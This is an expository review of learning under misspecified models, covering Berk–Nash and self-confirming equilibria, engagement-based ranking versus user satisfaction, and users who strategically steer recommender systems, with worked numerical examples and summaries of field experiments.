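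Their table of results gives this regime zero average regret, but this requires the winning model to rank the options correctly. Suppose the true averages are 0.5 for familiar songs and 0.6 for new ones. The habit model predicts 0.6 and 0.5, and the novelty model predicts 0 and 1.5. The drifts are 0.12 and 0.40, so the habit model wins from any starting belief short of certainty. The app then plays familiar songs and loses 0.1 per round. The novelty model is much less accurate about both options, yet acting on it would have produced no regret.

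### The resting points of learning

Economists model the states in which learning can stop as equilibria. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player takes the action that is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about the results of the actions that people actually take, but they can be wrong about everything else.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo relaxed the requirement that beliefs be correct. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner takes the best action given its belief, and the belief gives positive probability only to the models that best fit the data its actions produce. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* explains, self-confirming beliefs must match the data for every action in use, whereas Berk–Nash beliefs need only fit as well as any other model in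 the hypothesis class.

The lock-in example contains both kinds of equilibrium. An app that has settled on the habit model predicts a score of 0.6 and gets 0.6, so it is in a self-confirming equilibrium, which is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An app that has settled on the novelty model predicts 1 and gets 0.9. It is only in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because its prediction is wrong but closer to 0.9 than the habit model's prediction of 0. The app using the novelty model has no long-run regret, while the app using the habit model loses 0.3 per round even though its predictions are accurate.

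*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* analyses an instructor with a wrong model of students. A student performs twice, and the two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's feedback has no effect. The instructor praises or criticises the first performance, and assumes that the second will equal the first plus the effect of the feedback, plus noise. Students usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

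The instructor's choices affect the size of the error. Suppose the penalty for misrepresenting a performance is 1.81 times its distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average, about one in six. The instructor then believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 and praise lowers it by 1.53. As the penalty falls, praise becomes rarer, and with no penalty the instructor would only criticise. Observing more students would not correct the belief, because the instructor's model leaves out regression to the mean.

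Some wrong models do no harm in equilibrium. In another example from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income but assumes that the rate is constant. Suppose effort x brings an average income of x and costs x²/2, and the tax on an income of z is 0.1z². The best effort is 0.83. A worker who uses the average tax rate as the rate on the next unit of income chooses 0.91. A worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to past taxes chooses 0.83, because the line, though wrong in general, has the right slope at the income the worker earns. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, proves an upper bound on the long-run loss from a wrong model when actions also affect future conditions, as savings affect wealth.

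### Which equilibria learning can reach

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* proves that, under mild conditions on the players' models, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. It also proves that if behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. Neither result guarantees that behaviour settles, or that learning can reach a given equilibrium.

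Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that the behaviour of a monopolist with a wrong model of demand may never settle. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* gives a numerical version. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside those ranges.

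If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, revenue is 20, and every best-fitting line predicts revenue above 50 at the low price, so the seller lowers the price. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging the low one in 35 rounds out of 36. The seller then believes the two prices bring in the same revenue, although the high price brings in 48 less.

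A seller who never randomises can still produce such a mixture. Esponda and colleagues track the share of rounds in which a learner takes each action, and show that in some of Nyarko's examples these shares converge even though the price never does. They prove that whenever the shares converge, the limit is an equilibrium in a slightly broader sense. They also give examples in which the shares never converge. Giacomo Lanzani has shown that agents who suspect their model is wrong can cycle too.

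When behaviour does settle, not every Berk–Nash equilibrium is a possible limit. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved in 2021 that the limit must be *uniform*, meaning that the action is optimal under every belief that best fits the resulting data, not just one. With finitely many actions, an equilibrium is stable if its action remains optimal after a small change in belief, because the learner then keeps taking that action and the data keep supporting the belief. Esponda and colleagues also distinguish equilibria that attract the action frequencies from those that repel them. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models chatbots that flatter their users and finds cases with one equilibrium, several equilibria or endless cycling.

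In 2018, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Strack studied an overconfident agent that is certain of an inflated view of its own ability and learns only about its circumstances. In a simplified version, a worker's output is ability plus 2x, where x is effort, and effort costs x²/2. The best effort equals the return on effort, which is 2. The worker starts with the correct estimate of this return but overestimates their ability by 0.75.

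Output is then 0.75 lower than the worker expects. The worker will not revise the estimate of ability, so they conclude that the return on effort is 2 − 0.75/2, or about 1.63, and reduce effort to match. Output falls short again, and the estimate drops to 1.54, then 1.51, and finally 1.5. This assumes that the worker holds each level of effort long enough for chance to average out, and judges by the latest results. At 1.5 the worker predicts output correctly and has no reason to change. Learning has raised the loss per round (half the squared distance from the best effort) from 0.07 after the first revision to 0.125.

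A worker who estimates the return at 0.5 also correctly predicts the resulting output, so 0.5 is another equilibrium, but a repelling one. A worker who starts with an estimate of 0.6 revises it to 0.75, 1, and then 1.25, and ends up at 1.5.

Errors can persist even when the learner's belief about ability is not fixed. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study learners who estimate both the ability term and the return on effort, and whose hypothesis class contains the truth. To separate the two, a learner needs data from different levels of effort. With each observation, the precision of the estimated return grows by roughly the squared distance between current effort and the average of past efforts. Effort settles as the estimates do, and this distance shrinks so quickly that the total precision remains finite.

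Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost every true value, the estimated return is then certain to converge to a wrong number. Learners with the same starting belief can end up overconfident or underconfident, depending on early luck. The theorem requires actions to vary smoothly with the belief, and to change even when a revised belief predicts the same result for the current action. A learner that maximises each round's expected reward can satisfy both conditions, and many automated advertising systems might do so. A learner that aims to keep the predicted result at a fixed target does not satisfy both, and it can often learn the truth. The theorem also does not cover Thompson sampling, which adds random variation to the actions.

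### More than two models

Dai and colleagues extend their analysis to any finite number of models, M, and options. They compare every model with one reference model, so the belief becomes a list of M − 1 log-odds. For each model, they list the average change in each of these log-odds when the learner acts on that model. The overall drift is the average of these lists, weighted by the current belief.

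If no set of weights makes the overall drift zero, the belief moves to the edge of the possible range, where at least one model has almost no probability. If some set of positive weights makes the drift zero, the learner has a balance point. Beliefs can keep fluctuating among all M models only if a balance point exists, but having one does not guarantee that they will. In the lock-in example, beliefs move away from the balance point at 69%.

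Either of two conditions guarantees that the learner's beliefs fluctuate forever. One is that the drift points back towards the balance point from everywhere else. The other, which is easier to check, is roughly that any shift in belief leads the learner to collect data that counteract the shift, and that the noise is small relative to this effect. If every shift reinforces itself instead, and the noise is again small enough, the learner discards some models, and which ones remain depends partly on chance. The same analysis then applies to the remaining models. With three models, for example, the learner may discard one and switch between the other two forever.

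These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With two models, the signs of the drifts determine the outcome, except in ties. With three or more, some shifts in belief can reinforce themselves while others fade, and such cases may satisfy neither condition. Dai and colleagues do not classify these cases, but say that beliefs could move in regular cycles or more irregularly.

They also estimate how likely a balance point among all the models is. If the drifts are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability for M models is 2^(1 − M), which is one half for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. A learner with many wrong models is therefore unlikely to keep switching among all of them, although it may still switch among a few. Models that designers write for the same users probably share errors, so independence is a strong assumption.

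The analysis does not cover hypothesis classes with a continuous range of models, where the outcome can differ. In a pricing example from Dai and colleagues, a seller knows that average sales equal an intercept minus a slope times the price, but has the wrong value for the slope. A seller who overestimates how strongly buyers react to price can lock in to one price but cannot keep switching prices forever, while one who underestimates it can.

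Suppose the true intercept is 12.5 and the true slope 1.5, while the seller assumes a slope of 1 and considers only the intercepts 8 and 12. The best prices under these two models are 4 and 6. The drift is +2 at the low price and −2 at the high one, so the seller charges each half the time and earns an average of 23.5. A seller with the same wrong slope who considered every intercept, and always charged the price with the highest expected revenue, would settle on an intercept of 10 and a price of 5. That price earns 25, compared with 26.04 at the best possible price. Considering every intercept ends the switching and reduces the loss, but the seller still loses about 1 per round because the slope is wrong.

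## A feed that takes time spent for satisfaction

The recommenders in the earlier sections could measure what they were trying to increase, such as clicks or scores. A platform that wants satisfied users usually can't measure satisfaction, so it measures *engagement*, which is observable use such as clicks, likes or time spent. Economists call inferring what people want from such choices *revealed preference*. Kleinberg and colleagues work out how much harm this inference can do even when a platform wants only to make its users happy.

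### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user views a feed one item at a time, and two selves share the decision to stop. The *impulsive self* reacts only to the current item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the *reflective self* decides whether to continue. It looks ahead and takes into account the items that impulse will make the user consume. It also decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

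The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Once its interest ends, it gets nothing from further items. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

A visit therefore starts with items the user wants. There is always one, a second follows with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each brings a net value of v − W. Once interest ends, the user stays only as long as the items keep appealing to impulse. The expected number of these extra items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p), and each costs W. Adding the two parts gives

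expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9. The last column below gives the utility a platform would infer if it knew v and W but assumed users have no impulsive self.

| p | Session length | True utility | Inferred utility |
|---|---|---|---|
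| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When p rises just above 10/11, the user quits and session length drops from 20 to zero. A platform that raises p step by step, keeping each change that lengthens sessions, would see longer sessions at every step until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. If only p varies, sessions keep getting longer until the user would rather stay away, so the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. The platform sees no sign of trouble until the user leaves, and that user may have been one of its heaviest.

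Before that, someone who visits daily at p = 0.9 loses 9 units per visit compared with p = 0, or about 3,300 a year. Total regret grows linearly with time if p stays fixed, and faster than linearly if the platform keeps raising p, because the loss per visit then grows too.

### Why session data cannot reveal the problem

When sessions lengthen from 10 items to 19, p may have risen from 0 to 0.9, leaving the user with a utility of 1. Or the content may have become better at holding real interest, with p still at 0 and q up from 0.9 to about 0.947, for a utility of 19. A platform whose hypothesis class contains only users without an impulsive self will always conclude that the content got better, because that explanation fits best among the models it considers, even when it is wrong.

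Adding impulsive users to the hypothesis class doesn't fully solve this. In the model, swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If v = 3 and W = 1, content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives a utility of 16, and swapping the two values gives a utility of 1, but the average session is 14 items in both cases. A platform could work out the two values from a large enough record of session lengths, but not which one measures interest and which measures impulse.

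### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to party food. A host who refills an empty salad bowl is probably giving the guests what they want, but guests may finish a bowl of potato chips and wish the host would take it away. The researchers call content with a high p *moreish*.

They prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only because it is more moreish, or because it holds interest for longer but gives less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. The second problem can arise without any impulsive self. If p = 0 and a platform pads its lessons so that q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while v falls from 2 to 1.4, sessions double to 20 items and utility falls from 10 to 8.

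Engagement is a good guide if the available content rules out both problems. Suppose that p never exceeds α, and that every item's average value is within β of some common value v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement then costs the user at most

2βL + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where L is the average session length with the best content. If α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and L = 10, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a utility of around 10. The bound grows with L because a small shortfall on each item adds up over a long session.

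Much real content probably lies between salad and chips, since things that appeal to impulse are often enjoyable too. Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.9 as before, but v = 2 + p, so that more moreish items are also more valuable. Utility then rises from 10 at p = 0 to 14.7 at p = 0.68, and falls to zero at p = 0.95. Session length at the same three values of p keeps rising, from 10 to about 12 to nearly 30. A platform that checked early on would find that engagement tracked satisfaction, but would be wrong to rely on that result later.

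### Data that separate the cases

In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so visits provide information that scrolling does not. Suppose v = 2 and q = 0.9, and that people differ in what else they could do with their time, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. At p = 0.5, everyone uses the app and the average session is 11 items. At p = 0.8, 93% use it and the average is 14. At p = 0.9, only 55% use it, and the average is 19. Sessions get longer throughout, but total viewing per hundred people rises from 1,100 items to 1,300 and then falls to 1,050. The platform can therefore detect the problem if it counts the people who stay away.

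Surveys can answer the question that session lengths leave open. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, beyond a certain length, longer sessions are better for the user if q exceeds p and worse if p exceeds q. With v = 3, a 40-item session is worth about 57 on average when q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, and about −14 when the two values are swapped. Even a noisy survey after each session could detect a difference that large. Surveys produce far less data than scrolling, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content the platform has, then relying on engagement data where it agrees with the surveys.

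A platform can also ask users how long they wanted to stay. At p = q = 0.9, users wanted 10 items and consumed 19. This gap indicates how moreish the content is, but minimizing it is a poor goal, since a user who never visits has no unwanted use.

A platform can also test for moreish content by changing its design. Suppose a tenth of the feed is suggested breaks, each as long as an ordinary item, with no value, no appeal to impulse and no effect on the user's interest. At p = q = 0.9 and v = 2, the breaks shorten sessions from 19 items to about 15 and raise utility from 1 to 4.6. At p = 0, users still view ten real items, but the breaks take up some of their time and lower utility from 10 to 8.9. A sharp fall in viewing after a platform introduces breaks is therefore evidence of moreish content. Autoplay encourages longer viewing, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than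 of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

These tests depend on the model's assumption that returning to an app is a less impulsive decision than continuing to scroll. That assumption can fail when people open the app out of habit or because of a notification. The model also assumes that users can judge what a visit is worth to them, that their tastes are fixed, and that they don't click or skip to steer the feed.

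### Where engagement and stated preferences part

Twitter's own experiments found that its engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site than a feed of the latest posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also preferred the tweets this ranking chose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

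They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier. This fits the idea that some content attracts attention even though users don't want it, but the problem was concentrated in political tweets.

Ranking by stated preferences also had a drawback. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest, and it was less angry and less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include, because it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for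 engagement.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied how people explain the gap by interviewing 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant put together a news feed for a fictional person, which was meant to make them less tempted to give respectable answers about themselves. The participants judged these feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the feeds' sources were more reliable. In choosing posts, they weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out the four people whose answers matched their behaviour.

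*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which changed real feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, four designed to reduce political hostility and one to increase knowledge of the news. Under the alternatives, daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People's ratings of their recent experiences on social media, combined into an index, fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and well-being did not change measurably.

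On X, people spent more time while their reported experience of social media got slightly worse. This is weak evidence that time spent and satisfaction conflict, because the index covers social media in general and combines all five alternatives. Most of the decline came from two of the five, one that inserted news from credible sources and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant to read or may have displaced posts that people valued. If so, the designers of the alternatives also misjudged what users wanted, even though they were not trying to maximise engagement.

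### The case for revealed preference

Behaviour is useful evidence of what people want because it is plentiful, covers every item a person sees, and takes some of the person's time. Answering a survey takes almost none, and the answer may reflect what the person would like to be seen to want. Somebody who asks for documentaries but watches comedies every night may be wrong about their own tastes. Kleinberg and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that the reflective self is right.

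In several large experiments, engagement and stated satisfaction have also risen together. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a short-video feed that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained to predict the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%, and Meta used its predictions to adjust the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

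The same survey question supplied both the training data and the measure of success, so it was not a fully independent test. People may also rate a video as interesting on impulse while scrolling. Even so, the test shows that using stated preferences need not reduce engagement, though not that the two would still agree if Meta maximized engagement. A platform that has not yet found its most engaging feed can often improve both at once, as in the example where moreish items were also more valuable.

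Whether users come back is another check on whether extra time reflects satisfaction. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that at Pinterest, a site where people save images, a model that helps users revisit what they have saved increased time in the app by 0.39% and active users by 0.1%. If the extra time had come only from impulse, the model of Kleinberg and colleagues would predict fewer active users.

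Netflix found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement Netflix made during the period. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. People also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes or to the end, and gave 0.57% more positive thumbs ratings.

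The share of titles that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because better recommendations lead people to play titles they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to suit them less well. A worse-than-average title can still be worth watching if the viewer values it more than what they would otherwise have done with the time, but the experiment did not measure this. It included no survey of satisfaction and reported no effect on cancellations, so it only partly supports revealed preference.

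### How much a return visit proves

Platforms have looked for survey questions that predict whether people will keep coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several companies had found at least one, although the results depended on the wording and on how the company defined retention. They knew of no clear public evidence for this at the time.

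Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. After a video, they asked people one of three questions: how likely they were to return for more posts like it, whether it had been worth their time, or how well it matched their interests. Each question received between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. A model that used only behaviour and background data predicted correctly in 78% of cases whether people would watch videos the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

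This result weakens the case for using return visits to measure satisfaction. If people came back because their time had been well spent, their answers about a video's worth should have helped to predict their return. One video may be too small a part of a visit for its worth to matter, or next-day visits may depend more on habit than on reflection. In either case, a platform that optimises for next-day return can't assume that it is promoting what people value on reflection.

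Bakhshi and colleagues also used predicted answers to the question about returning to adjust the platform's ranking in a 14-day test. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. They note that neither this test nor next-day prediction establishes longer-term value to users. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm, longer than this test or the 60-day Netflix experiment. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users know what a visit is worth and quit as soon as it is worth too little. Real users may need months to find out, so a test that ends earlier can show longer sessions but not the users who later quit.

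## Users who change their behaviour to steer the algorithm

Many people click or skip in order to steer their feeds, but the model of impulsive and reflective selves assumes that they don't. For example, a listener may skip a song they enjoy because playing it to the end would bring many more like it.

This listener would play the same song to the end if the algorithm ignored skips, which the exogeneity assumption rules out:

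P(response | item, algorithm) = P(response | item)

If this holds, a platform can use responses collected under one algorithm to predict the results of another.

Users' responses can also depend on things other than the recommended item even when users aren't trying to steer the algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended.

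### A game between a user and a platform

Cen and colleagues model deliberate steering as a repeated game. The platform first commits to a hypothesis class and to an algorithm that turns its current belief into recommendations. The user, who knows both, then chooses a rule for responding to each item. After every response the platform updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

A *naive* user gives whatever response is best at the moment, so their rule for responding is the same under every algorithm. A *strategic* user works out what the platform will eventually infer under each possible rule and picks the rule with the best long-run result. Because strategic users consider only the long run, a platform can't discourage steering by waiting before it uses new data.

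Cen and colleagues find the limiting belief by repeated elimination. They discard a user model if some other model in the class has a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence whatever the platform currently believes, then repeat this with the remaining models until they can discard no more. The platform's belief is certain to end up among the models that remain, and often there is only one.

Their main example is a film recommender, though the numbers below are this report's own. The catalogue has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and the platform considers three kinds of user. A *horror fan* clicks on 75% of horror films and no comedies, a *comedy fan* does the reverse, and an *omnivore* clicks on 75% of everything. The platform recommends a random film 2% of the time, and otherwise recommends films in proportion to their predicted click probability. It earns 1 for each click. The user gains 1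 from clicking on a film they like and loses 1 from clicking on one they dislike.

Suppose a user likes 75 of the horror films and 50 of the comedies. None of the three models describes this user. If the user is naive, the first click on a comedy eliminates the horror-fan model, under which that click had zero probability, and the first click on a horror film likewise eliminates the comedy-fan model. Only the omnivore model remains, so the platform shows both genres equally and gets 62.5 clicks per hundred recommendations.

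A strategic user ignores all comedies, including the ones they like. Each ignored comedy multiplies the odds that the user is a horror fan rather than an omnivore by four, because an omnivore would have ignored it only a quarter of the time. Ten ignored comedies multiply the odds by about a million. The feed becomes 99% horror, and the user clicks on 74.25 of every hundred films.

Both sides gain, and with these payoffs strategic behaviour can never hurt the platform as long as its algorithm stays the same. A naive user clicks only on films they like, so their payoff equals their number of clicks. A strategic user's payoff is at least as high as the naive user's, and their number of clicks is at least as high as their own payoff, because each click on a disliked film adds to the clicks but reduces the payoff. More generally, Cen and colleagues find that steering helps the platform when its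 interests and the user's are sufficiently aligned.

### Why the platform sees nothing wrong

The platform's model predicts that a horror fan will click on 75% of horror films and no comedies. For the strategic user, this gives 74.25 clicks per hundred films, which is exactly the number the platform observes. For the naive user, the model predicts 75 clicks, but the platform observes only 62.5. The strategic user's record therefore fits the model better than the naive user's does.

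The trouble starts when the platform considers a new algorithm. Suppose it plans to show films a tenth as often if a filter marks them as toxic, and the filter happens to mark the 75 horror films this user likes and the 50 comedies they dislike. The platform calculates the effect from its current belief:

| Situation | Clicks per hundred |
|---|---|
| Old algorithm, forecast and result | 74.3 |
| New algorithm, forecast | 73.7 |
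| New algorithm, user still ignores comedies | 22.7 |
| New algorithm, user has switched to ignoring horror films | 90.4 |

The forecast is for a slight fall, so the platform would probably keep the old algorithm. A short trial would seem to confirm that decision, because clicks would collapse before the user adapted. In the long run the new algorithm would have done much better, since it still shows comedies freely and this user likes them. This assumes that the platform starts learning afresh. If it kept the old record, it would already have concluded from the clicks on horror films that the user was not a comedy fan.

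The filter in this example is contrived, but Cen and colleagues prove a more general result. Even if the hypothesis class closely approximates every possible way of behaving, there can be a user and a tiny change to the algorithm for which the forecast is about as wrong as possible. They assume that the variance of the platform's payoff is similar across beliefs and users' rules. They don't show that such large errors are typical. But if users are naive, the forecast error shrinks to zero as the hypothesis class becomes finer, provided that similar beliefs lead to similar recommendations.

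Switching to a signal that users don't think about helps only temporarily. For example, Facebook might stop relying on likes and measure how long people pause on a post. Once users learn this, they can start to control their scrolling too.

### When a better set of models makes things worse

Adding models to the hypothesis class normally helps, or at least does no harm. When users are strategic, however, it can reduce the platform's payoff, because it can take away the users' means of steering the algorithm.

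Now suppose that the user likes 50 horror films and one comedy, and that the platform expects fans to click on 99% of the films in their genre. The user again passes for a horror fan by ignoring the comedy, and clicks on 49.5 films per hundred. The platform expected 98, so its engineers can see that something is wrong. They add a fourth model, of a person who clicks on half of all films. This model fits the record far better than the horror-fan model, because almost all the films in the record are horror films and the user clicked on half of them.

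The fourth model, however, leads the platform to show both genres equally. To pass for a horror fan again, the user would have to click on about 85% of horror films, including many they dislike, for a payoff of about 15 per hundred. Behaving naively gives a payoff of 25.5, so the user stops steering. The platform's clicks also fall to 25.5 per hundred, about half the level before the improvement.

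The engineers correctly predicted how the new model would fit the old behaviour, but overlooked that this behaviour was a response to the old class of models. A class that included this user's actual tastes could solve the problem, but the platform cannot be sure in advance whether an expanded class includes them.

### The music-player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding people for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip, restart or move around within songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences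 in what the algorithm played.

The researchers independently varied the study's stated purpose and what participants heard about the algorithm. They told half the participants that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would use their behaviour to recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. Everyone then did a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, a third of participants heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third heard that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third heard nothing new.

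Compared with people who were told nothing new, those who were told about likes and dislikes used these buttons 2.9 more times (standard error 0.7), and those who were told about listening time used them 3.0 fewer times (standard error 0.7). These two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 uses respectively, a difference of about 80%, although the algorithm was the same. People in the listening-time group also seemed to vary their listening times more from song to song, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

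The prospect of personal recommendations also changed behaviour, raising likes and dislikes by 3.6 (standard error 0.7), skips within the first five seconds by 3.0 (0.97), and other clicks on the player by 6.9 (2.6). Average listening time per song fell by roughly a fifth. These participants seem to have hurried through songs, and enjoyed them less, to give the algorithm more information. The effect on likes and dislikes was about three times as large for people who used music recommenders more than once a week as for others, which makes sense if frequent users care more about good recommendations. Participants over and under 35 both responded, though the younger ones relied more on fast skips.

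Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people who heard about likes used them more. It does not explain well why people who heard only about listening time used likes less, or why people who were promised recommendations clicked more, even though nobody had mentioned clicks.

The experiment is good evidence against exogeneity, because the number of likes depended on what people believed about the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that people misrepresent their tastes, since someone who likes more songs when they think likes affect recommendations may mean every like. Even sincere likes can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms. If a new algorithm gets more likes, users may prefer its choices, or they may be working harder to correct it.

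Evidence of misrepresentation comes from the survey afterwards, which asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked, browsed privately, or kept several accounts. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of people as clearly steering algorithms in daily life, 28% as not doing so, and the rest as unclear. The 47% figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to agree. In a separate question, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour during the study, but some of them had received no new information and may have just been getting used to the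 player.

Some people also try to steer what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also models how this can work. Many recommenders summarise a large table of ratings by its strongest patterns and so lose the tastes of small groups. If enough mainstream users overrate a niche item, the small group's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. If they overrate it too much, the recommender starts to treat them as members of the group. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, this kind of collective action greatly improved recommendations for readers of niche books and hardly affected overall accuracy. The platform can benefit, but its data now includes clicks that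 are poor evidence of the tastes of the people who made them.

### How far ahead a user must look

A user who steers the algorithm gives up something enjoyable now for a better feed later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how patient a user must be for this to be worthwhile. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to accept an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to maximise the total time spent, and it learns what kind of person the user is from their choices.

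Suppose there are two items. The tempting one holds people longer but is worth only 8 to this user, while the other is worth 10. Most other users really do prefer the tempting item, so the algorithm shows it by default. A user who always accepts it gets 8 per round. One who refuses it gets nothing in the first round, but the refusal identifies them and brings 10 in every later round. With a discount factor γ, refusing is better if

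γ × 10 / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ),

or γ > 0.8. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds a person takes into account, the user must look at least five rounds ahead. In general, the required horizon is

r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting)),

where r is the value of each item to the user. If the tempting item were worth 9.5, the horizon would be 20 rounds. A user who falls short of it never steers, and loses 2 per round in the first example, or about 2,000 over a thousand rounds. This is linear regret again, but here the cause is the user's impatience rather than the algorithm's failure to learn. The paper assumes that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves.

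A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the required horizon. The user must still refuse the tempting item some of the time, because an algorithm that maximises time spent will keep showing it to anyone who always accepts it, even if the click has shown that they prefer the other item. If the tempting item holds people twice as long, the user has to accept it less than half the time, but because the click identifies them, they no longer have to refuse it completely. If the click lowers the user's utility by 0.5, the first round is worth up to 8/2 − 0.5 = 3.5 instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.25.

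The click shortens the horizon less when the item is more tempting. If the item held people ten times as long, the user could accept it less than a tenth of the time, and the same click would reduce the horizon only to 4.85 rounds. A button of this kind therefore helps users least when the conflict between time spent and value is greatest.

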